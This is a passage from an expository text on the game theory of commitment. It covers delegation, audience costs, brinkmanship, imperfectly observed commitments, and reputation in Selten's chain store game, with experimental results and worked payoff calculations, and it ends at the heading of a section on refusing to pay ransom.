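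A government can use its legislature in a similar way. American officials who are free to strike the best bargain they can over tariffs or foreign aid may end up conceding the disputed points, because their partners believe the United States would rather concede than break off the talks. If a law fixes the American position, the officials have no authority to concede. But the other government must see that Congress is not due to meet in time to change the law. Otherwise it can ask the officials to go back for new instructions.

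The same condition applies to a private agent. A board of directors can authorise its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house. If the board can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows this, the agent has nothing more to offer. A messenger carrying a final offer is in much the same position if he is so far from the sender that nobody can contact the sender before the deadline.

Narrow instructions can also protect against extortion. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one of them might threaten to raise some unrelated tariff unless it gets its way. The threat is of little use if the other side's representatives are allowed to discuss only cheese and cars.

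An agent may have different incentives from the player it represents, as well as limited authority. Schelling jokes that the right of way in traffic formally goes to the first driver who is fully and visibly insured against everything. That driver has no reason to avoid an accident, so the other driver must yield. The other driver can't respond by buying the same insurance, because no company will insure him once the first driver has a policy.

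A commitment is hardest to undo when a machine carries it out, because nobody can plead with a machine. Slantchev notes that many countries have procedures that automatically impose import duties when another country subsidises its exports. Automatic military retaliation is far more dangerous, because a warning system sensitive enough to catch every attack will sometimes react to a harmless event, such as a satellite falling back to earth. When the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air during the Cold War, it had them fly to fixed points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made an accidental war less likely, but it also returned the decision to people.

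All of these arrangements can fail if the other side doubts them. Slantchev gives the example of an authoritarian leader who can't believe that Congress constrains an American president. If the constraint is real, that leader may push for a concession the president has no power to make, and the talks collapse.

### What delegates do in experiments

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, studied delegates in a simple ultimatum game. Proposers who made their offer through a delegate received a larger share, whether using one was required or optional. This result is puzzling for the theory of commitment because a proposer in an ultimatum game already makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so a delegate adds no power to commit. Fershtman and Gneezy conclude that people must have another reason to use delegates.

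The responder could commit by sending a delegate whose pay gives him a reason to reject low offers. Chlaß and Miettinen report that responders in Fershtman and Gneezy's 2001 experiment gained from delegates whose incentives the proposer could observe. When proposers could not observe the delegation, however, Fershtman and Gneezy found that responders got less than they would have alone, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tough offers.

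Blame may explain the proposers' gain. A responder who wants to punish a greedy proposer may be less sure whom to punish if somebody else made the offer. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports some behaviour that fits this idea. In its experiment, proposers could let a third party decide the split and could tell the responder whether they had done so, but the responder could not check. A significant number of proposers chose the split themselves but claimed to have delegated the decision, which suggests that they expected some advantage from appearing not to be responsible.

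Fixed instructions were less powerful than Schelling's examples might suggest. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers set upper or lower limits on what an agent could offer. After the researchers accounted for the offers these limits ruled out, agents treated a limit much like a suggestion about what to offer.

Delegation can also commit a firm to producing more, as the leader does in Stackelberg's duopoly. An owner who pays the manager a bonus for sales, in addition to a share of profits, gives that manager a reason to expand output, and a rival who knows this should cut back. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners chose between this contract and one based on profits alone. Theory predicts that they would choose the sales bonus, but they rarely did. Given how the managers behaved, the owners were right to avoid it. When only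 one manager had a sales bonus, the managers didn't produce the quantities that the theory predicts, so the bonus didn't bring the owner the expected advantage.

### Arguing a commitment away

An opponent who can't buy off the enforcer may still be able to argue that the commitment doesn't apply. Suppose a union has publicly committed itself to a wage increase that matches productivity. Management can suggest that productivity has several meanings and that its own offer satisfies one of them. If the members can no longer tell whether their leaders have kept their word, the leaders lose little by accepting. Schelling calls this casuistry. It can weaken a commitment that the committed side would rather keep, or give that side an excuse for a moderate concession it has already decided to make.

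An opponent who concedes moves closer to one's own position, but he also suggests that his earlier commitment was a sham and that he will give way again. He will hesitate to concede if he expects it to hurt him in every later dispute. To help him concede, the other side therefore has to offer an interpretation in which he never really gave way, and so give up some of the benefit of his concession.

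A related tactic is to change what the parties are negotiating about. If a union has committed itself to a particular wage, management can offer fringe benefits that have no clear wage equivalent, so the final settlement is hard to compare with the original demand. This lets the union back down without losing face, but if management foresees this, it has less reason to take the original demand seriously.

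Arbitrary figures are hard to defend. If a union says that it will accept nothing below $2.07½, management can reasonably ask why $2.02¼ wouldn't do. Nothing distinguishes the two figures, so a small retreat does little harm. Round numbers are somewhat easier to defend. A principle such as matching the cost of living is better still, even if it produces exactly $2.07½, because a union that accepts less has abandoned the principle and can't easily appeal to it next year. Schelling gives the example of a government that has consistently refused to recognise regimes that took power by force. If it rests its demands on that principle, it puts the principle at risk, so its opponent may believe that it would let the talks break down before conceding.

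Vague threats are also easy to back out of. Once a threat has failed to deter, the person who made it and the person who ignored it usually both want to avoid carrying it out, and any ambiguity helps them. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had done so, and the plan was not very believable. Schelling concludes that a threat should apply to visible acts and leave little to judgment. This sometimes means punishing people for something unimportant but easy to observe, such as carrying a weapon, instead of for using it.

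An opponent may also move in steps too small to count as a violation. Slantchev calls this salami tactics and imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin this way, first with military advisers, then with tanks for training, then with troops to keep order. None of these steps is plainly an invasion. A possible defence is to divide the threat as well. A donor's threat to end all aid over a small misuse of funds is hard to believe, but the donor can instead cut aid slightly after each misuse. The first few cuts hurt little, and they make the threat of later cuts more believable.

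### What leaders pay at home for backing down

A leader who makes a public threat relies on voters to enforce it. They may think less of a president who promises to defend an ally and then does nothing. Political scientists call this domestic penalty an audience cost. It is harder to undo than the house buyer's single bet, because a foreign government can't pay millions of voters to forgive their president.

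Schelling described the tactic in 1956 without using the term. He observed that national representatives often seem to make public statements before negotiations to stir up opinion against any concession. He also noted that governments may differ in how well they can do this, and that a democracy may find it easier or harder than a dictatorship. A government that can't stir up its own public in this way can try to neutralise the tactic by insisting on secret talks.

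James Fearon formalized the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two governments face each other in a public crisis, and at each moment either can back down, attack or let the crisis continue. A government that backs down suffers at home, and these audience costs grow as the crisis continues. Fearon showed that the government with the greater audience costs is less likely to back down. If voters in democracies punish retreat more reliably, then democratic leaders should be able to make more convincing threats.

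Fearon's theory assumes that audiences punish leaders for backing down, and Michael Tomz tested this with survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked Americans about an imaginary crisis in which one country invaded another. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, and others read that the president threatened to use force and then didn't. The invaded country fared the same in both versions, but respondents disapproved more of the president who had made the empty threat. Disapproval tended to be greater when the president had escalated further before backing down.

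In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined historical crises and found little evidence that leaders are bound by the fear that voters will punish them for backing down from a public threat. Leaders usually avoided the clear public threats that would have committed them. Voters cared more about whether they liked the policy than whether it matched an earlier statement, and an insult to national honour could anger them even if the president had made no threat. Authoritarian opponents often didn't seem to understand or believe that a democratic leader was bound.

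The two kinds of evidence have opposite weaknesses. Tomz could isolate the effect of an empty threat because he assigned the versions of the story at random, but his respondents judged a fictional president who had no chance to explain himself. The historical record covers real presidents, but leaders who expect heavy punishment will avoid making threats they might have to drop, so the retreats on record may be the ones that brought little punishment. Both findings may well be correct. If a leader's payoff from war were 5 lower than from backing down, an audience cost of 1 would show up clearly in a survey, but the leader would still be better off retreating. The penalty of 2 in the incumbent's contract was also too small to change the incumbent's choice.

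### Threats that leave something to chance

Leaders who don't like to commit themselves tend to say that they may respond, rather than that they will. Schelling considered this normally a weak threat, because the speaker can still choose not to act, and the opponent can guess that when the moment comes the speaker will back down to avoid being hurt. The threat is much stronger if what happens next isn't entirely up to the speaker.

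Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe it. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. The first person only has to accept some risk of drowning.

A threat can work even if it creates only a small risk of disaster. Suppose the target would lose 10 by yielding and 1,000 in a disaster. If holding out leads to disaster with probability *p*, the average loss from holding out is 1,000*p*, which exceeds 10 whenever *p* is above 1%. At 1.5%, the average loss is 15, so a target that compares averages will yield, and the threatener gains nothing more by threatening certain disaster.

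A threat to run a small risk is also easier to believe because carrying it out harms the threatener less. If the threatener would also lose 1,000 in a disaster, carrying out a threat of certain disaster means losing 1,000 for no remaining purpose. Running a 1.5% risk of disaster means losing 15 on average, which a government might well accept.

A threatener also loses less on average by threatening a small risk of disaster instead of certain disaster when the target may be unable to comply. The target may have lost control of its own forces, or may already have bound itself to go ahead. If disaster would be a loss of 1,000 to the threatener, and there is one chance in twenty that the target can't comply, the threatener's expected loss is 50 with a threat of certain disaster and 0.75 with a threat of a 1.5% risk.

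The calculation changes when the aim is to make an opponent stop something it is already doing. Schelling imagines a box with a roulette wheel inside that spins every day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner sets it going and can't switch it off until the opponent complies. If the risk is too large, the box may start the war before the opponent has had time to give way. Even a 1% risk each week adds up to nearly 10% after ten weeks and about 41% after a year.

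If the owner can switch the box off, both sides are in a contest of nerves. Suppose the weekly risk is 0.2%, which gives the target an expected loss of about 2 for each week it holds out. A target that could end the contest by giving up 10 will still hold out if it expects the owner to switch the box off within four weeks. Schelling concedes that starting a risky process doesn't by itself win the contest, but it does mean the opponent can no longer win just by waiting.

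Schelling thought that ordinary crises work somewhat like such a box, though no government owns one. Warning systems give false alarms, officials misread each other's intentions, and a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. He defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one doesn't completely control. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom, and neither the person standing on it nor anyone watching can be sure how likely a fall is.

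Schelling describes a small force that can't escape from disputed ground as a series of trip wires, rather than the single one people often describe, which either sets off a general war or doesn't. Each wire may or may not set off the war, and the chance of war grows as the attacker crosses more of them. Because of this risk, a limited war can deter even if the defender doesn't expect to win it. He thought that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky and because the other side's response could raise or lower the risk.

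The target has to judge the size of the risk, and nobody can simply tell it the number. As Schelling says, a government can't announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to act in ways that make the situation feel less controlled. If the true risk is 1.5% but the target thinks it is 0.5%, the target expects to lose only 5 by holding out, so it will hold out, and both sides will run the full risk for nothing. They won't learn much from surviving either, because a crisis ends without disaster 98.5% of the time when the risk is 1.5% and 99.5% of the time when it is 0.5%.

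## Whether the other side can see the commitment

A player who commits without the opponent knowing loses flexibility without changing what the opponent does. If the incumbent in the entry game secretly signs its contract, which carries a penalty of 3.5, the rival enters anyway. The incumbent then fights a price war and earns 1 instead of the 4 it would have earned without the contract.

In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, and nobody can switch it off. The Soviet leaders plan to announce it at a party congress the following Monday. An American general who has never heard of the machine sends his bombers before then.

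Most opponents see more than the general did but less than everything. They hear second-hand reports, or they have to spend money to find out. In theory, a commitment can be much less useful when opponents see it almost perfectly than when they see it perfectly.

### How a little noise can undo a commitment

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the leader's advantage disappears if the follower has even a slight chance of getting a false report of the leader's move. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with a game much like Bagwell's example. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first. The descriptions of the actions are added here, since the participants saw only "left" and "right".

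| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader pushes** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Holding back earns the leader 1.60 more than pushing, whatever the follower does. If they move simultaneously, she therefore holds back, he stands firm, and she gets 3.20. If she moves first and he sees her move perfectly, she pushes, he yields because yielding gets him 2.40 instead of 0.80, and she gets 4.80.

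If the follower's report of the leader's move is wrong one time in a hundred, there is no equilibrium in which she always pushes and he acts on the report. Players' expectations are correct in equilibrium, so he would already be certain that she had pushed. He would treat a report that she held back as an error and yield anyway. But if he yields whatever the report, she can hold back and get 6.40 instead of 4.80.

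In one equilibrium, however, she always holds back. The follower treats any report of a push as an error and stands firm, so pushing would earn her only 1.60 instead of 3.20. With perfect observation, this equilibrium would fail Selten's test, because a follower who saw a push and stood firm would knowingly give up 1.60. With noise, he stands firm because he believes she held back.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows why the size of the error rate doesn't matter. Suppose he initially thinks she pushes with probability *m*, and reports are wrong with probability *e*. After a report that she held back, he should think she pushed with probability *me* / (*me* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *e*)). If *m* is exactly 1, this probability is also 1 for any *e* above zero.

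Bagwell shows that the noisy game has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes as simultaneous play under two assumptions. The first is that the follower has only one best reply to each of the leader's actions. If he had two equally good replies, he could use the report to choose between them without being worse off, and the leader might then have a reason to influence the report. The second, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) note in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, is that every report is possible after every action. If some report could come only from a push, the follower couldn't dismiss it as an error.

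### A slightly unpredictable leader

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They showed that the noisy game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

With a 1% error rate, the leader in this equilibrium pushes 99% of the time. A report that she held back is equally likely to be true or false, because she holds back as rarely as reports are wrong. At those odds, yielding and standing firm both earn the follower 2.80 on average, so he is willing to choose at random. If he yields after about half of such reports, she has just enough reason to push.

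| Error rate | How often the leader pushes | How often the follower yields after a report that she held back | Leader's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.78 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.60 |
| 25% | 75% | Never | 4.00 |

Even with a 10% error rate, the leader keeps 1.40 of the 1.60 that commitment would give her if observation were perfect. This equilibrium disappears when the error rate exceeds 25%. Pushing lowers her payoff by 1.60, and she gains 3.20 if it changes the follower's reply from standing firm to yielding, so it must raise the probability that he yields by at least 0.5. If reports are accurate with probability *a*, pushing raises the probability of a "push" report by 2*a* − 1, which reaches 0.5 when *a* is 0.75. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found the same limit by computer for Bagwell's payoffs.

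Turocy also found a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely pushes, so theorists need a way to choose among the three. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the one in which she usually pushes. But according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Oechssler and Schlag modelled how players might learn or evolve towards an equilibrium and found that almost all of these processes led to the simultaneous-play outcome. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show that for games with more players, except for special payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noise-free game survives a small amount of noise.

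### What people did with unreliable reports

Huck and Müller recruited 120 economics students in Berlin and assigned 40 to each of three treatments, with error rates of 0%, 1% and 10%. Half the students in each treatment were leaders and half were followers. They kept these roles for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

In the noisy treatments, the leader wrote her choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. A draw from 100 numbered chips then determined whether the follower would get a true report of that choice. In the 1% treatment only chip 100 produced a false report, and in the 10% treatment chips 91 to 100 did. The experimenters wrote the report on the outside of the envelope and sealed it, and the follower had to choose before opening it.

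| Round | Leaders who pushed, no noise | Leaders who pushed, 1% noise | Leaders who pushed, 10% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 4 | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 5 | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

If Bagwell's equilibrium described these players, the leaders in both noisy treatments would have learned to hold back. Most leaders facing 10% noise did hold back in the first round, but many switched to pushing as they gained experience. Huck and Müller ran an extra ten-round session at that noise level with 22 more people. Only 3 of the 11 leaders pushed in the first round, but 9 pushed in each of the last three. The other two said they found holding back less risky.

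Followers mostly believed the reports. Across the noisy sessions, they stood firm after only 16 of 212 reports of a push, and leaders apparently noticed and pushed more. The followers' trust was reasonable. Even in the last round with 1% noise, when 19 of 20 leaders pushed, a report that a leader had held back would have been true about 84% of the time.

The leaders' final choices came close to the mixed equilibrium, and Huck and Müller could not statistically reject it for them. The followers' choices fit it less well. In equilibrium, followers told that a leader had held back would yield 49% or 37.5% of the time, depending on how noisy the reports were, but over all rounds they yielded only about one time in seven. They seem to have treated the report as the move itself.

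Fewer leaders pushed at the end without noise than with 1% noise. Huck and Müller suspect boredom, since only 3 of the 23 decisions to hold back in the noise-free treatment followed a bad experience with pushing. That treatment also used ordinary decision sheets instead of envelopes and draws, so the difference doesn't show that noise helps a leader.

### Whether the follower has anything to learn

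Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer trace Bagwell's result to the follower ignoring the report because he is certain he already knows what the leader has done. In practice he will usually have some doubt about her preferences, beliefs or good sense, so the report is useful to him. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that private information can make the report useful even in pure-strategy equilibria. If the leader's action depends on costs that only she knows, for example, the follower can't predict it exactly and has a reason to use the report.

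Missing the commitment altogether is different from getting a false report of it. Suppose the follower in Huck and Müller's game sees the leader's move with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. If he expects her to push, he yields when he sees nothing. Pushing then earns her 4.80, and holding back earns her 6.40 − 3.20*p* on average, so pushing is better if *p* exceeds one half. A commitment can therefore survive in a pure-strategy equilibrium when he sees it 60% of the time, though it cannot when he always gets a report that is 99% accurate. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make the same calculation for a similar game and get a threshold of three quarters.

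### Paying to look

A follower may also have to pay to learn exactly what the leader did. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) study contests in which two players spend money to win a prize, as rival lobbies do. They show that any cost of looking, however small, removes the leader's advantage.

Suppose the prize is worth 30 to the leader and 20 to the follower, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. If they choose their spending simultaneously, the leader spends 7.20, the follower spends 4.80, and the leader earns 10.80 on average. If the follower can first see the leader's spending for free, the leader spends 11.25, the follower spends only 3.75, and the leader earns 11.25 on average.

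Now suppose he has to pay a penny to look. If he expects her to spend 11.25, he can save the penny and spend 3.75 without looking. But if she knows he won't look, she does better to cut her spending to about 6.90. He can work this out, so he won't expect 11.25. The only expectations that prove correct are those of simultaneous play, in which she spends 7.20 and he spends 4.80.

In Huck and Müller's game, the leader could give the follower a reason to use the report by randomising slightly. In the contest, she has no reason to randomise, because one level of spending is always strictly best for her. Morgan and Várdy prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of the contest therefore leads to the same spending as simultaneous play.

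The result changes if the follower can pay to see the leader's performance instead of her effort. Morgan and Várdy call this a tournament and give the example of a long jumper who sees how far a rival has jumped. Luck affects the distance, so the second jumper learns something from it even if he has correctly predicted the first jumper's effort. If the cost of looking is low enough, he looks, and the leader keeps her full advantage. In lobbying, by contrast, a lobby's spending may be easy to discover, but nobody knows how effective it was until the legislature votes.

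Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, extend the negative result to standard models in which firms compete on quantity or price. They also find that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. In quantal-response equilibrium, one of the models they use, players usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes, so a follower who thinks the leader might make a mistake has a reason to check the leader's move. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Morgan and Várdy found in an earlier experiment that leaders kept their advantage when observing their move was cheap and lost it when observing was expensive.

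### Seeing only some of the leader's past

A follower may have to judge a leader's mixture from a limited number of her past actions. If he treats their frequencies as her true probabilities, even a tiny amount of uncertainty makes her ideal mixture a poor choice in most games that aren't zero-sum, according to *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*. That mixture leaves him almost indifferent between replies, so a slightly unrepresentative sample can change his reply.

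In Conitzer's game, choosing Down 51% of the time earned the leader 2.49. Now suppose the follower has seen 101 of her past choices and chooses Right only if most of them were Down.

| How often the leader chooses Down | Chance that the follower chooses Right | Leader's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 58% | 1.65 |
| 60% | 98% | 2.36 |
| Always | 100% | 2.00 |

If the leader chooses Down 51% of the time, she does worse than if she always chose it. At 60%, she gives up a little of the ideal payoff but avoids most of the loss from sampling errors. She needs a wider margin if the follower has seen fewer of her past choices. When the follower has seen only 11, she earns about 1.91 by choosing Down 60% of the time and about 2.18 by choosing it 75% of the time.

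*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* recommends this kind of adjustment in general and proves that the leader's payoff approaches the ideal as the number of observations grows. It also shows that the leader can gain very little by misleading the follower about her mixture.

### Refusing to look

A follower can sometimes gain by making sure that he won't see the leader's commitment. In Huck and Müller's game, he gets 2.40 if the leader knows that he will see her move and 4.80 if she knows that he won't. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that the leader's awareness of his knowledge hurts him, not the knowledge itself. If he could see her move without her suspecting it, he would lose nothing.

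A person can also defeat a threat by being unreachable. Suppose the rival in the entry game orders its managers to enter the market, sends them somewhere nobody can contact them until the launch, and tells the incumbent what it has done. Signing the contract would then lead to a price war without keeping the rival out, so the incumbent has no reason to sign.

The rival has to cut off contact before the incumbent signs. If the rival already knows about a signed contract, cutting off contact doesn't remove the incumbent's incentive to fight. The incumbent must also know that the rival's managers are out of reach. Otherwise it may sign in the hope of deterring them, and they will enter and start a price war that neither company wanted. Unreachable managers will also miss useful warnings and attractive offers.

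In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people understand the advantage of not looking. Two players, A and B, each demanded part of 100 points. If their demands added up to 100 or less, each got what they demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing. Before A made the first demand, B had to decide whether to see it.

If A knows that B will look, A can demand 99 and leave B to choose between 1 point and nothing. If A knows that B won't look, they are in effect choosing simultaneously. Many divisions are then possible in equilibrium, but an equal split is the obvious one. B should therefore refuse to look if A will learn of the refusal. Otherwise B should look, because refusing can't influence A's demand and B may need to know what that demand is.

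In the experiment, 254 people in Copenhagen played 15 rounds in fixed roles with randomly chosen partners. When A could see B's decision, the share of B players who refused to look rose from less than 40% at the start to more than 85% by the end. When A couldn't see it, B players refused only 18% of the time on average. The table shows B's average earnings in points.

| | B refuses to look | B looks |
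| --- | --- | --- |
| **A knows B's decision** | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| **A doesn't know B's decision** | 21.4 | 33.7 |

When A could see that B had refused to look, A demanded exactly 50 in about 90% of cases. When A didn't know whether B had refused, A demanded about 60 on average, and B players who hadn't looked demanded an average of 49. The two demands often added up to more than 100, in which case both players got nothing.

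B's visible refusals to look barely changed A's earnings, which averaged 46.1 points when B refused and 45.9 when B looked. A asked for more when B looked, but B players often responded to greedy demands by asking for too much themselves, so that both got nothing. In a comparison treatment where B always saw A's demand, about 22% of B players did this when A asked for 65, and 70% did when A asked for 80.

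B players learned to refuse partly from experience, becoming more likely to do so when refusing had paid well in earlier rounds. They also had an easy alternative to giving in, since almost everyone recognises an equal split. Poulsen and Roos describe a duopoly experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann in which many players waited to see what their rival would produce, even though moving early was always better. Poulsen and Roos suggest the danger of waiting is easier to see when people are dividing a fixed sum than when they also have to work out how two firms' outputs affect their profits.

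## Reputation, and refusing to pay ransom

In most of the commitments so far, something outside the player, such as a contract, a legislature or a missing steering wheel, penalized backing down or made it impossible. The prospect of future dealings can have the same effect. A player who will meet many opponents may carry out a threat against the first, even at a loss to itself, because giving way would encourage the others.

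Schelling thought that pledging one's reputation was a powerful way to commit, and sometimes the only one. A union that deals with many plants can credibly say that a concession at one would hurt it at the rest, while a management with a single plant and a single union can't make that argument. People use the same tactic when they say, "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else." The tactic works only if outsiders can learn both what the player demanded and what the player finally accepted. If a union can settle in secret, it can give way without damaging its reputation, so its reputation doesn't commit it to its demand.

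### The chain store and its last town

Suppose the incumbent from the entry game owns shops in 20 towns. It faces a different possible rival in each town, one after another, and each rival sees what happened in the earlier towns. As before, the incumbent earns 10 in a town if the rival stays out, 4 if they share the market and 1 if it starts a price war. The rival gets 0, 4 and −2 respectively.

A price war in the first town costs the incumbent 3 compared with sharing the market. If it deters even one later rival, the incumbent gains 6 in that rival's town, so fighting early looks worthwhile.

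Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, found that game theory doesn't support this if everyone knows which town is last. In the twentieth and last town, the incumbent has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would cost 3 and wouldn't keep the last rival out, so the incumbent shares there too, and that rival also enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every rival enters and the incumbent earns 80 in total, instead of the 200 it could have earned if its threat had worked.

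Selten called this a paradox because it clashes so sharply with how a sensible person would probably play. He thought that explaining real behaviour would require allowing for limited rationality, and he suggested a theory in which people make decisions on three levels.

The unravelling starts from the last town, so it requires everyone to know which town that is. Suppose instead that after each town there is a probability *c* of another. A price war still costs 3, but if it keeps all later rivals out, the expected gain is 6*c*/(1 − *c*), which is more than 3 whenever *c* exceeds one third. Deterrence can then be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. Entry and sharing in every town can be too, so the uncertain ending doesn't make deterrence likely.

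### A small doubt about the incumbent

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the assumption that everyone knows which town is last, but made the rivals unsure about the incumbent's preferences. The rivals think there is a small probability *p* that the incumbent is a stubborn type that prefers a price war to sharing the market, perhaps because its costs are unusually low or because it enjoys being tough. An ordinary incumbent can then gain by behaving like a stubborn one.

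The last rival knows that an ordinary incumbent will share, so it stays out only if it puts the probability that the incumbent is stubborn above two thirds, the same threshold as in the single-entry game.

The second-to-last town is more complicated. Suppose *p* is below two thirds when the rival there enters. If an ordinary incumbent always fought here, the last rival would learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway, so the incumbent would gain nothing by fighting. If an ordinary incumbent never fought, a price war would prove that the incumbent was stubborn. The last rival would then stay out, so an ordinary incumbent would gain by fighting. In equilibrium, an ordinary incumbent must therefore choose at random, fighting just often enough that a price war raises the last rival's suspicion to exactly two thirds.

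By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after a price war is *p* divided by the overall probability of a price war. For this suspicion to be two thirds, the overall probability has to be 3*p*/2. The second-to-last rival stays out if the probability of a price war exceeds two thirds, which happens when *p* is above 4/9. Each additional town multiplies the threshold by two thirds, so with *n* towns left, counting the present one, a rival stays out if *p* is greater than (2/3)ⁿ.

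| Towns left, counting the present one | Suspicion above which the rival stays out |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 44.4% |
| 5 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 3.9% |
| 11 | 1.16% |
| 12 | 0.77% |
| 18 | 0.07% |

A suspicion of 1% is therefore enough to keep rivals out while at least 12 towns are left. In the chain of 20, the first nine rivals stay out. An ordinary incumbent earns 90 from those nine towns and expects an average of 4 from each of the other eleven, for a total of 134, compared with 80 if there were no suspicion.

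These thresholds agree with the general formula in Kreps and Wilson's paper. Kreps and Wilson write the rival's payoffs as *b* from sharing, *b* − 1 from a price war and 0 from staying out, and the incumbent's, in the same order, as 0, −1 and *a*. Dividing the rival's payoffs in the entry game by 6 gives *b* = 2/3. Subtracting 4 from the incumbent's payoffs and dividing by 3 gives *a* = 2. With *n* towns left, a rival stays out if *p* exceeds *b*ⁿ. In their own example *b* is 1/2, and a suspicion of one in a thousand deters rivals until about ten towns are left.

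With eleven towns left, the rival enters because it now sees only about a 58% chance of a price war. If the incumbent shares, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and all the remaining rivals enter. If it fights, the suspicion that it is not ordinary rises from 1% to 1.7%, and then by at least half after each further price war. The next rival is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and enters half the time. An ordinary incumbent loses 3 by fighting but has an even chance of gaining 6, so it is willing to randomise between fighting and sharing.

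The incumbent also has to care enough about the later towns. If each town is worth less than a third as much to it as the one before, a price war would cost more than it gained, even if it kept out every later rival. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary incumbent then shares the market with the first rival that enters.

In the same issue of the journal, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) challenged the view that predatory pricing makes little sense because it is expensive and unlikely to drive a rival out. One of their arguments, which Kreps and Wilson summarise, requires even less doubt than a 1% suspicion. Even if every rival knows that the incumbent is ordinary, each will stay out if it isn't sure that the others know, because it expects the incumbent to fight it to deter the others. Selten's reasoning works only if the incumbent's ordinariness is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone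 knows that everyone knows it, and so on), and few real companies are that transparent.

### A guarantee for patient players

To get a single answer, Kreps and Wilson had to consider only one type of stubborn incumbent. They also excluded equilibria in which a price war makes rivals think the incumbent is *less* likely to be stubborn, since such beliefs seem perverse.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine dropped both restrictions in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). They proved a lower bound on what a patient player earns in every Nash equilibrium when facing a long series of opponents who each play once, care only about their own result, and see how the player acted in the past. The opponents must also start with a positive probability *μ* that the player is a type that always takes a particular action, such as fighting. Other strange types may also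 exist.

Let *π* be the probability of a fight above which an opponent is sure to give way. Let *δ* be the weight that the player puts on the next encounter relative to the present one. The player's average payoff is then at least

(1 − *δ*ᵏ) × *u*(worst) + *δ*ᵏ × *u*(commitment),

where *k* is ln *μ* / ln *π*, rounded down. The commitment payoff is what the player would get if it could openly commit to fighting. (If an opponent has several equally good replies, it is the lowest payoff among them.) The worst payoff is the least that the player can get in an encounter while sticking to the action.

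In the entry game, a rival enters only if it thinks the probability of a price war is two thirds or less. If the incumbent then fights, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that rivals assign to it being stubborn by at least 1.5. If that probability starts at 1%, eleven fights raise it to at least 86%. A twelfth would take it above 100%, so a twelfth can't happen. An incumbent that always fights will therefore meet at most eleven entrants, however long the series. An ordinary incumbent could adopt this policy too, so its equilibrium payoff is at least what the policy would earn.

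The incumbent gets 1 from each price war and 10 whenever a rival stays out. In the worst case, all eleven entrants come first, which gives an average of 1 + 9*δ*¹¹. This is 9.06 if *δ* is 0.99 and 6.12 if *δ* is 0.95. If *δ* is 0.90, it is 3.82, and the guarantee is useless because the incumbent can average 4 by sharing every market.

When a rival stays out, nobody learns how the incumbent would have reacted. This kind of hidden information weakens the guarantee in some games, but not here, because the incumbent goes untested only when a rival stays out, which is what the incumbent wants. The guarantee also assumes that the opponents have no reputations of their own. If a rival might itself be stubborn, the series can become a contest of endurance.

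### The argument for never paying

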